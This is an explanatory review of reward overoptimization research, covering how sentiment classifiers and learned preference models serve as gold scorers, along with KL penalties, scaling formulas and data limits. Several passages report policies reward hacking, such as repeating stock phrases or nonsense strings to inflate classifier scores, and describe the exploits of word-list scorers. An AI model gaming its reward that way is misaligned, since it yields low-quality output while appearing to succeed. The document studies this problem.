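Papers that report "sentiment" experiments can differ in what the optimizer receives, and this determines what their results mean.

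| Design | What the optimizer receives | What the researchers score with | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy | A proxy trained on the classifier's choices | The same classifier | How many labels are enough? Which method gains most? When does the gold score fall? |
| Direct optimization | The classifier's own score | The same classifier, often with other measures | Does the optimizer work? What else changes as sentiment rises? |
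| Two classifiers | One sentiment classifier | A different sentiment classifier | Do gains on one classifier carry over to another? |

The mock task and the IMDb experiment both include policies trained on a learned proxy and policies trained directly on the classifier. The two kinds of run differ only in the source of the reward. If a policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower gold score than one trained on the classifier, at the same KL divergence and with the same optimizer, the difference is due to the proxy.

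Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, compared learned reward models, the proxies, with a gold scorer, a sentiment classifier for IMDb reviews. Their method trains the reward model and the policy together, on comparisons and on demonstrations, which are examples of good output. With 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 demonstrations, they trained one policy by this joint method and another by the usual sequential method. They then scored each policy's outputs with both its own reward model and the gold classifier. The two sets of scores had similar distributions under the joint method but matched poorly under the usual one.

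This evidence is weaker than a text-by-text comparison, since two sets of scores can have the same distribution but differ on individual texts. A mismatch between the distributions can also come partly from the scorers' different scales. The demonstrations were also unusually good. Li and colleagues had trained a separate policy directly on the gold classifier, saved copies of it during training, and kept the outputs with the highest gold scores as demonstrations. A developer who doesn't know the true reward could not select examples that way.

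When a model is optimized directly against the gold scorer, there is no gap between proxy and gold to observe. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) included such a task in a benchmark for reinforcement learning on text. A small GPT-2 model continued IMDb reviews, and a classifier trained on IMDb labels supplied both the reward and the final sentiment score. To check fluency, they also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable under a reference language model.

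| Policy | Sentiment score (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Removing the penalty greatly raised the classifier's score, but it also worsened perplexity, and the policy learned to write stock phrases such as "worth watching" whatever the review was about. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. It is an example of the gap between the gold scorer and human judgment.

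The same paper also contains a mild version of the two-classifier design. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained reward classifiers on different amounts of data and scored the resulting policies with the classifier trained on all of it. They concluded that a better reward gives a better policy, but their PPO results support this mainly for the first tenth of the data. The policy scored 0.492 when the reward classifier had no training data, 0.598 when it had 2,000 labeled reviews, and 0.605 when it had all 20,000. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the usual variation between runs. All three are also far below the 0.838 that PPO reached without a KL penalty, so the policies had not been optimized very hard against the weaker classifiers.

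Zhang and colleagues used two classifiers with different origins to test a method for protecting the privacy of people who supply preference labels. For example, someone's choices between pieces of investment advice could reveal how much risk they would take. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding noise during training, so that the model would be almost the same whatever labels any one person had given. A number called the privacy budget sets the strength of this guarantee, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

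They made their proxy by taking a classifier trained on Twitter posts and retraining only its last layer on IMDb sentiment. The gold scorer was SiEBERT, the classifier that Rafailov and colleagues had used. The policies were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, and the data represented 2,500 users with ten labels each. At the same KL divergence, the new method reached a higher gold score than three other private methods, and all four did better with a privacy budget of 8 than with a budget of 3.

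One of the older methods protects users by flipping labels at random. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, with ten labels per user, a privacy budget of 8 leaves each label correct 69% of the time, and a budget of 3 leaves it correct only 57% of the time, which is close to chance. A fixed gold scorer is convenient for such a study because researchers can add a known amount of noise to the training and then measure the result with a scorer unaffected by that noise.

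The researchers can rank the privacy methods because all of them used the same starting classifier and gold scorer. But some of the proxy–gold gap would remain without any privacy noise, because the proxy and SiEBERT learned from different data and the researchers adjusted only one layer of the proxy. A small gap would not prove that the proxy is good either, since two sentiment classifiers may make the same mistakes.

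### Why researchers keep using sentiment

The most obvious reason to use a sentiment classifier to stand in for true quality is that it takes few resources. The 150,000 comparisons in the IMDb experiment required only a classifier and some computing time. Evaluation requires just as little, so Rafailov and colleagues could check 22 runs every 100 steps.

The experiments are also fast enough to repeat, because the models are small and the texts short. Ramamurthy and colleagues used a policy of 117 million parameters that wrote 48 tokens at a time, and they repeated their main settings with five random seeds. Repetition matters in reinforcement learning because two runs with identical settings can produce different results. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars out of the human evaluations of their sentiment policies because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which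 they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

Other researchers can also repeat the work, because a fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time. The IMDb reviews and the classifiers are public, Ziegler and colleagues released code for their method, and Ramamurthy and colleagues released a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues could therefore reuse the short review openings and gold classifier that Rafailov and colleagues had used two years earlier, though with newer and larger policies.

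Sentiment is convenient partly because it is easy to learn, but this limits what the experiments can show about harder goals. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task with human labelers, 5,000 human choices worked about as well as 20,000. (The mock task had needed more, but its aim was to match direct optimization on the classifier's score, and the model was smaller.) Labeling only the starting policy's outputs also worked as well as continuing to label new ones as the policy changed. For summaries, however, labelers preferred the policy trained with continuing labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The researchers suggested that the tasks might differ because language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labeled examples. A team that had tested only sentiment could have concluded that labeling the starting policy's outputs was enough.

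## Where sentiment falls short as a measure of quality

A sentiment classifier can give a near-perfect score to a text that nobody would want to read. Researchers who use one as a gold scorer know this, and Ziegler and colleagues described their mock reward as "complex but somewhat artificial". Only some of their results hold despite the mismatch between sentiment and quality.

### A perfect proxy

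The argument against reading sentiment experiments as evidence about quality has three premises:

1. The gold scorer rewards positivity and nothing else.
2. A text can become more positive and worse at the same time.
3. The experiment compares the proxy with the gold scorer, and neither of them with readers.

If these are true, an experiment can find a proxy–gold gap of zero while the quality of the text collapses.

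Text can become more positive and worse at the same time. In the mock task, Ziegler and colleagues got higher rewards by letting the policy move further from its starting point, but the text became less natural. The same thing can happen when people judge the sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on human choices of the happiest continuation and printed nine random samples from it. Seven of the nine mention a smile, while none of the nine from the untuned model do. In one excerpt, three characters go to a police station to help some terrified villagers. In all three sampled continuations the police officer smiles at them, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens. These continuations are happier than the untuned model's, but they hardly suit the story.

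Suppose a policy writes three kinds of film review, and the proxy copies the gold scorer exactly. The gold scorer is a sentiment classifier that scores the reviews in log odds. The last column shows the quality score that readers would give, which the experimenters never see.

| Review | Starting probability | Gold score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.49 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bland praise | 0.49 | 3 | 0.6 |
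| Gushing repetition | 0.02 | 8 | 0.1 |

The experimenters then apply best-of-n sampling with the perfect proxy.

| n | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 6.63 | 6.63 | 0 | 0.24 |

The experimenters would report steady improvement and no overoptimization, although quality has fallen by two thirds.

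A proxy that matches the gold scorer less closely could even produce better text. Suppose the proxy mistakenly scores gushing repetition at 1, the same as a balanced review. Best-of-64 then almost always returns bland praise, with a gold score of 3 and a quality of 0.6. The experimenters would conclude that the proxy's mistake had reduced the gold score to less than half of what was achievable, when it had more than doubled the quality.

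### Whether the gold scorer needs to be good

Someone defending the method can accept all of this. The researchers are studying how a learned approximation fails under optimization. They need a fixed target for that, but it doesn't have to reward good writing.

The defense is partly convincing because nobody has settled what causes overoptimization in practice. Lambert lists several candidates: the reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit its training data, or policy training may introduce its own errors. A fixed gold scorer, even a sentiment classifier, lets researchers examine these causes separately. They can enlarge the proxy, give it more labels, or remove it and train the policy directly on the gold score.

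But how a proxy fails also depends on how hard its target is to learn. If a proxy can learn the target almost perfectly from a few thousand comparisons, optimization has few errors to exploit, and the gold score may keep rising throughout the experiment. With a harder target, the same number of comparisons could leave many errors, and the gold score might peak early. Ziegler and colleagues' human experiments on sentiment and summarization provide some evidence for this, since only summarization clearly benefited from new labels as the policy changed.

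Rafailov and colleagues included unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers the probability of rejected ones, among the simpler methods in their IMDb experiment. They left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless text there. One of its summaries of a Reddit post consists largely of the word "when". Those experiments also used larger models, and their prompts were whole Reddit posts or user queries instead of the first few words of a review, so the harder target may not be the whole explanation. Still, testing the method only on sentiment would not have shown that it couldn't write a summary.

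The defense therefore holds for the claim that overoptimization can happen, and for experiments that isolate a cause. It doesn't justify carrying over the numbers, such as how many labels are enough or the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks, because they depend on the target as much as on the method.

### What a star rating measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. These experiments call the classifier's output both "sentiment" and "true quality", but it measures sentiment much better than it measures quality.

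A review classifier learns from ratings that record what the reviewer thought of a blender or a film, not how informative or well written the review is. A well-argued attack on a bad film belongs at the bottom of the classifier's scale, and "Loved it!" belongs near the top. Even a classifier that predicted every rating correctly would rank "Loved it!" higher, so improving its accuracy would not help.

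Quality also has several dimensions, and they can conflict. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem with summaries. A labeler might be able to judge clearly whether a summary was accurate and whether it covered the important points, but usually had to choose among summaries that each failed in some way. This made consistent labeling difficult even for the researchers. A sentiment classifier scores text on only one dimension, so the simulated labeler never has to make such a trade-off. This helps make the experiments clean, but a proxy for human preferences has to learn how people make those trade-offs.

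A classifier can be inaccurate even as a measure of sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues chose larger models for the IMDb experiment partly because the default ones had given somewhat inaccurate rewards. Within the experiment, the gold scorer is correct by definition, so they were presumably comparing its scores with their own reading of the texts. This small, informal check of construct validity changed which classifier they used as ground truth.

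### The prompt and the KL penalty

Sentiment depends much less on the prompt than quality does. A good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. For example, "A sponge" solves the riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, but it is wrong for nearly every other prompt. By contrast, "What a wonderful evening" is positive after almost any opening.

An extreme case shows what this does to the optimal policy. Suppose the score of a prompt x and continuation y is a sum,

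r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y),

so that each part contributes its own positivity. The difference between two continuations of the same prompt is then b(y₁) − b(y₂), and the prompt has dropped out. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. With a score of this form, the gold scorer therefore ranks continuations in the same order for every prompt. The prompt affects the optimal policy only because the starting policy finds some continuations more probable than others after that prompt.

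A neural classifier isn't exactly additive. For example, words may count differently after an excerpt that ends in "not". But the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty behaved much as it would if the classifier were additive. They printed two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are the same string of nonsense, though one excerpt concerned a woman's love for a man and another the possibility that someone had not been aboard an aircraft that exploded.

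The KL penalty kept the other policies coherent and on topic, which is why Ziegler and colleagues called it an important part of the definition of their style tasks. The gold score itself may rank nonsense first, in which case only the weight of the penalty determines whether the policy writes it. Suppose the best fluent continuation has log odds of 5 and a nonsense string has log odds of 8, and the starting policy writes the nonsense 10²⁴ times less often. By the formula for the optimal policy, nonsense overtakes the fluent text when

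e^(3/β) > 10²⁴,

which happens when β falls below about 0.054. Nothing about the gold scorer changes at that point.

An accident during one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs with human labels separated the influence of the reward from that of the KL penalty. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was still drawn toward natural language while it minimized the labelers' approval. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon continued even innocent openings with text that was readable but always sexually explicit.

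The penalty is a poor substitute for a gold scorer that measures coherence, because it discourages every departure from the starting policy, including improvements. It can keep text about as coherent as the starting policy's, but it does not reward greater coherence. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' untuned model continued one line of dialogue with "corset and corset and a blasted corset", and the penalty discourages moving away from that kind of text as much as moving toward it.

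The gold score does not measure coherence, so in a plot of gold score against KL divergence, the divergence is the only sign that coherence might be at risk. A high gold score at a low divergence is reassuring mainly because the policy is still close to a starting policy that was fluent.

### Saturation

A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so scores bunch together near the top as a policy's text becomes more positive. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 look equal, but their log odds are 6.9 and 9.2. The step between them is slightly larger in log odds than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, which takes a text from neutral to clearly positive, but more than 400 times smaller in probability.

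The gold score can appear to rise or fall depending on the scale. Suppose that early in training, the classifier gives every text a policy writes a 0.99 probability of being positive. Later, 90% of the policy's texts score 0.9999 and the other 10% are neutral, at 0.5.

| Stage | Mean probability | Mean log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Late | 0.95 | 8.3 |

On the first scale the policy has passed its peak, while on the second it is still improving rapidly. Shifting the gold scores or changing their units never causes such a reversal, but converting probabilities to log odds can, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Ziegler and colleagues averaged log odds, while Ramamurthy and colleagues averaged a sentiment score between 0 and 1, so a peak on one scale may not be a peak on the other.

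Log odds avoid the ceiling on probability, but they give large rewards for differences in the classifier's confidence that readers may not notice. A policy rewarded with the probability would have gained little extra reward by going as far as the nonsense strings.

The choice of scale doesn't change the training comparisons, because probability and log odds always put two texts in the same order. However, a simulated labeler that always picks the higher score records the same preference for 0.9999 over 0.999 as for 0.9 over 0.1. Once most outputs are very positive, many of the labels reflect tiny differences in the classifier's confidence. Rounding can remove these differences. In bfloat16, a number format widely used for language models, 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to exactly 1, so they would tie.

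### Review language in fiction

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories, with a reward from a classifier of Amazon reviews, and it sometimes wrote as if it were reviewing something. After an excerpt that ends with a character, Ailia, rising to her feet as calmly as she can, one continuation reads, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." After a passage about a local politician, another sample recommends reading the story again. Such sentences would be good evidence of a positive rating in a product review, but in a novel they are little evidence of whether the scene is happy.

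The samples written without a KL penalty suggest cruder shortcuts, meaning features that a classifier relies on because they happened to go with high ratings. The repeated words include "sound" and "easily", which would fit praise for headphones. When Ziegler and colleagues added a bonus for varied output, the strings also included "Love this ride" and the first names Liam and Chloe. The names themselves express no sentiment, and the samples alone can't show whether reviews that mentioned a Liam were often positive or the policy used the name as filler to earn the bonus.

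A researcher could check whether a name affects the score by deleting or replacing it and scoring the text again. Because a gold scorer is a fixed function, thousands of these tests would be easy to run. If swapping names changed the score, the classifier would be mismeasuring sentiment, whether or not sentiment is a good measure of quality. This error would also count against the premise that the gold scorer rewards only positivity, but it would strengthen the argument from a perfect proxy, because a perfect copy of the classifier would include its shortcuts and the proxy–gold gap would still be zero. Learned preference models used as gold scorers have exploitable errors too.

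Ziegler and colleagues also compared the policy trained on the classifier with one trained on 5,000 human choices, using 1,024 excerpts from held-out books. Three labelers judged each excerpt, and a majority preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases.

This result combines a difference in domain with a difference in concept. The classifier had learned from reviews but was scoring fiction, while the human labelers were judging fiction throughout. The concepts differed because a positive review expresses approval of a product, whereas Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for the "most positive and happy" continuation. They told labelers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the mood implied by events. Labelers also had to treat offensive content as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive, a rule that a classifier trained on star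 ratings does not have.

To separate the effect of domain from that of the classifier's concept of positivity, researchers could ask people to label Amazon reviews under the instructions for fiction, train a new classifier on those labels, and use its scores on stories to train a policy. If that policy still lost heavily to the one trained on human choices about fiction, the domain would be the more likely cause. If it did almost as well, the original classifier's main problem would be its concept of positivity.

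The comparison also favored the winning policy, because the labelers came from the same pool that had supplied its training data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such an evaluation shows that a policy has fitted its labelers' judgments, not that those judgments capture what matters. The labelers were asked to judge sentiment, so the 77% shows that the classifier was a poor guide to what they meant by sentiment, but it does not estimate how far sentiment is from quality.

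Training on the classifier probably still helped. The policy trained on human choices beat the untuned model in 88% of cases, a wider margin than its 77% against the classifier's policy. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across the three policies, the classifier's policy would beat the untuned model about 69% of the time:

log(0.88/0.12) − log(0.77/0.23) ≈ 1.99 − 1.21 = 0.78, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.78)) ≈ 0.69.

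On the log-odds scale, that is about two fifths of the improvement that 5,000 human choices brought. Optimizing for a flawed gold scorer can therefore bring some of the same improvement, although the two-fifths figure is an extrapolation from two comparisons, not a measurement.

### Word lists and mixtures

Simplifying a toy gold scorer further can make it more transparent. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned policies to continue IMDb reviews, using a reward based on VADER, a list of words with sentiment ratings. Each rating is the average of ten people's scores on a scale from −4 to +4. The reward adds up the ratings of all the words in the opening and continuation, divides by 5, and cuts off the result at −10 and +10. Marks and colleagues added these limits because PPO training collapsed without them.

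This gold scorer has obvious exploits. A word rated +3 adds 0.6 to the score, so repeating it 17 times reaches the maximum. Fifty repetitions score no higher because the scorer is designed to saturate. It also ignores negation, giving "not great" full credit for "great". Between its two limits, the score is exactly additive, so the prompt cancels out of every comparison.

These faults mattered little for Marks and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether a tuned model's internal activations reflect the feedback from its training. They trained a probe, a small model that estimates from the activations how much reward the tuned model associates with a word, and compared its estimates with the list's ratings. If the list rates "precious" as positive but the probe gives it a negative value, they can trace the disagreement to that word. That would be much harder with a neural classifier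 whose score depends on the whole text.

If the gold scorer is a word list, a proxy that adds up word values could recover the list from enough comparisons. It would then score any combination of those words correctly, however unlike its training data, and err only on words it had rarely or never seen. A proxy for a neural classifier has no such guarantee, because either network can give an unexpected score to familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement. Two experiments on "sentiment" could therefore show quite different patterns of overoptimization.

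Other researchers have scored brevity as well as sentiment. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) simulated two groups of annotators who want different things from IMDb reviews. The majority's gold score depends only on brevity, while the minority's is 70% sentiment, as scored by a classifier, and 30% brevity. An older method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and optimizes the policy for whichever group is worse off. It does badly when the minority supplies few labels. Their method adds to the reward model a layer that learns from both groups' labels.

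| Minority's share of the data | Minority gold score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority gold score, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

A policy trained on the gold scores reached 0.808. Because the gold scores are known, researchers can measure both how much the new method gains and how much room for improvement remains. That would be hard with real minority annotators, whose labels are assumed to be scarce. But Mukherjee and colleagues also built in a preference for brevity that the two groups share, and their method is designed to exploit shared preferences. How much it would help real groups depends on how much those groups have in common, which the experiment can't measure.

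A simulated labeler with two components at least trades sentiment off against brevity. A review that scores 0.99 for sentiment and 0.2 for brevity gets a total of 0.75 and loses to one that scores 0.8 and 0.9, which gets 0.83. But the total hides how positive the reviews are, which a pure sentiment score would show. A mean total of 0.687 could come from very positive but long-winded reviews (0.90 for sentiment and 0.19 for brevity) or from short, lukewarm ones (0.60 and 0.89). Researchers need to plot the components separately to see which one a policy has sacrificed.

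Adding brevity doesn't bring the gold scorer much closer to quality. "Loved it!" scores well on both sentiment and brevity, and neither component rewards giving a reason. The weights can also produce odd results. In a second task, on school mathematics problems, Mukherjee and colleagues give the majority a gold score that is 20% correctness and 80% brevity. A wrong answer with perfect brevity scores 0.8 and beats any correct answer whose brevity score is below 0.75.

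## What experiments with learned preference models as gold have found

Researchers can bring the gold scorer closer to what people want by using a reward model trained on people's choices among answers. Gao and colleagues took their gold scorer from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Labelers had compared answers to a broad range of requests, so this 6-billion-parameter model's scores depend on what the prompt asks for and on several qualities at once. The sentiment classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used scored only sentiment, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

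A learned preference model is a harder target for a proxy to learn. Gao and colleagues measured each proxy's loss on held-out comparisons, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the proxy gave to the winning answer, averaged over pairs. A proxy that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. After 8,000 comparisons, the average loss across proxy sizes was still 0.655, about what a proxy would get by giving every winner a 52% chance, which leaves many errors that optimization can exploit.

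Gold scorers also predict people's choices imperfectly. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward models matched labelers' choices about 70% to 72% of the time, even for labelers whose choices were not in the training data. An 8-billion-parameter gold scorer in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reached 75.2% on held-out human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the human comparisons behind the 70-billion-parameter gold scorer that Aouad and colleagues used. It reports accuracies of 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks for reward models. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show how much gold scorers have improved.

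Researchers usually make the gold scorer much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) say in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies repeated rounds of reward modeling and tuning, also justifies its 7-billion-parameter gold scorer by the difference in size. The proxies can't exactly copy a large gold scorer, but its size isn't evidence that its preferences resemble people's.

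### Two formulas for the gold score

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy had learned from 90,000 comparisons without label noise. (They dropped two smaller proxies that had done little better than chance.) They then looked for a formula relating the gold score to KL divergence, and found that simple ones worked if they used its square root, d = √KL. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the mean gold score R was close to

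R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

The best-of-n formula puts the gold score's peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400, and would return to its starting value at 25 nats. The gold score falls more slowly under the reinforcement learning formula. It peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain reaches zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

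The logarithm can't be right near d = 0, where it gives the curve an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope there, but it predicted later scores much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needed a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve nearly matched the logarithmic one. The formula summarizes the measured range well, but they didn't derive it from theory.

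*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested its best-of-n formula on results collected after the formula was chosen. The choice was based on results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the initial policy. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Such advance predictions are rare for fitted curves, but this one was a modest extension on the scale the formula uses. While n grew sixtyfold, d, the square root of the KL divergence, grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the paper fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and predicted the rest, which is a weaker test because the formula was chosen after whole runs had been seen.

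Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but their fits underestimated it at high divergences. Their formulas for the gold score can therefore help predict when that score will peak, but are less useful for predicting the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, it grows slowly, roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far more divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning begins with a wider gap between the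 two scores but reaches a higher gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies do better, and β falls smoothly as the proxy grows, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and explain the differences between runs by β alone. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for a proxy nobody has trained, but the prediction is sensitive to small errors in β. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

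More comparisons also help, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. To test whether the proxies just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss was 0.684, almost the same as after one pass (0.686), while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so Gao and colleagues warned that it might be peculiar to this set-up.

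Policy size made surprisingly little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same proxy–gold gap. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Two policy sizes are thin evidence for a general rule, and Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern when the proxy was a language model that reasons before giving its verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. They counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The larger policy in Gao and colleagues' runs moved less per step, so it would have taken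 more steps than the smaller one to peak at the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy settle sooner, but changing its weight had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given divergence from the initial policy. The penalty did raise the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. In experiments with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty large enough to prevent any decline in the gold score also reduced performance considerably.

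The reinforcement learning formula also gives a prediction about collecting fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds, trains a new proxy before each, and moves the policy a distance of d/k per round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it can't hold for very large k because the gain would grow without limit.

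### Whether the shape holds elsewhere

Gao and colleagues drew all their fits from one environment, InstructGPT, with mostly default training settings. The curves they saw in WebGPT looked similar. They doubted whether results from a synthetic set-up would apply to real labelers. One reason was that the errors of two reward models may be correlated.

Coste and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using public models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer trained on human preferences, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their reproduction was qualitative, so it supports the general shape of the curves more than the exact formulas. Even without human labelers, computing time limited how much optimization they could test. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors and reached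 only 8.4 nats.

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries. This win rate rose and then fell as they allowed more KL divergence, and policies with a loose KL limit often did best after only a quarter of the training data. GPT-4 had not supplied the training labels, so any mismatch between them and its judgements could also have contributed to the fall.

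Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, which supports measuring distance by d. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The fits are therefore good evidence that the gold score rises to a single peak and then falls as d increases, but weak evidence for choosing between a logarithmic and a linear term inside the brackets.

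### A limit set by the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues studied this question in September 2026 with a simplified mathematical model.

The model has a large stock of answers, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone picks M pairs of answers to compare without knowing their scores or which answers will suit the prompt. A policy then uses the results to choose a suitable answer, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. The starting policy chooses without regard to quality, so its mean score is μ. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain, which is the amount by which a policy's mean score exceeds μ.

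One part of the limit comes from K. The proof that gave the optimal policy for a known reward also showed that the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence can't exceed β log Z. There β was the weight of the KL penalty, and Z was the starting policy's average of e^(reward/β). Write t for 1/β, and measure rewards from μ. For normally distributed scores, Z is e^(t²σ²/2), so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

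This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The other part comes from M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. At most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt on average, and a policy can't do better than always choosing the best of them. Let L be the amount by which the best one exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tL) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(score − μ)) over the suitable compared answers. The average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average,

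average L ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

Choosing the best t as before gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A policy has to respect both limits, so

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The argument doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are, so the same limit holds when they are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit if M is large enough. This policy compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers and uses the resulting ranking to choose.

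More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. If σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.26 with 600 comparisons and 4.17 with 300,000. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only 4%. The policy also gains nothing from a divergence much above log(1 + 2pM), which is 8.7 nats with 300,000 comparisons.

### Testing the law for data

To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold scorer. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses using the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In both cases they used the starting policy's responses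 and trained no policy against the proxies.

They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peak scores, using four choices of f. For four of their settings, the table gives R², the share of the variation in peak scores that each curve explains.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
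| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

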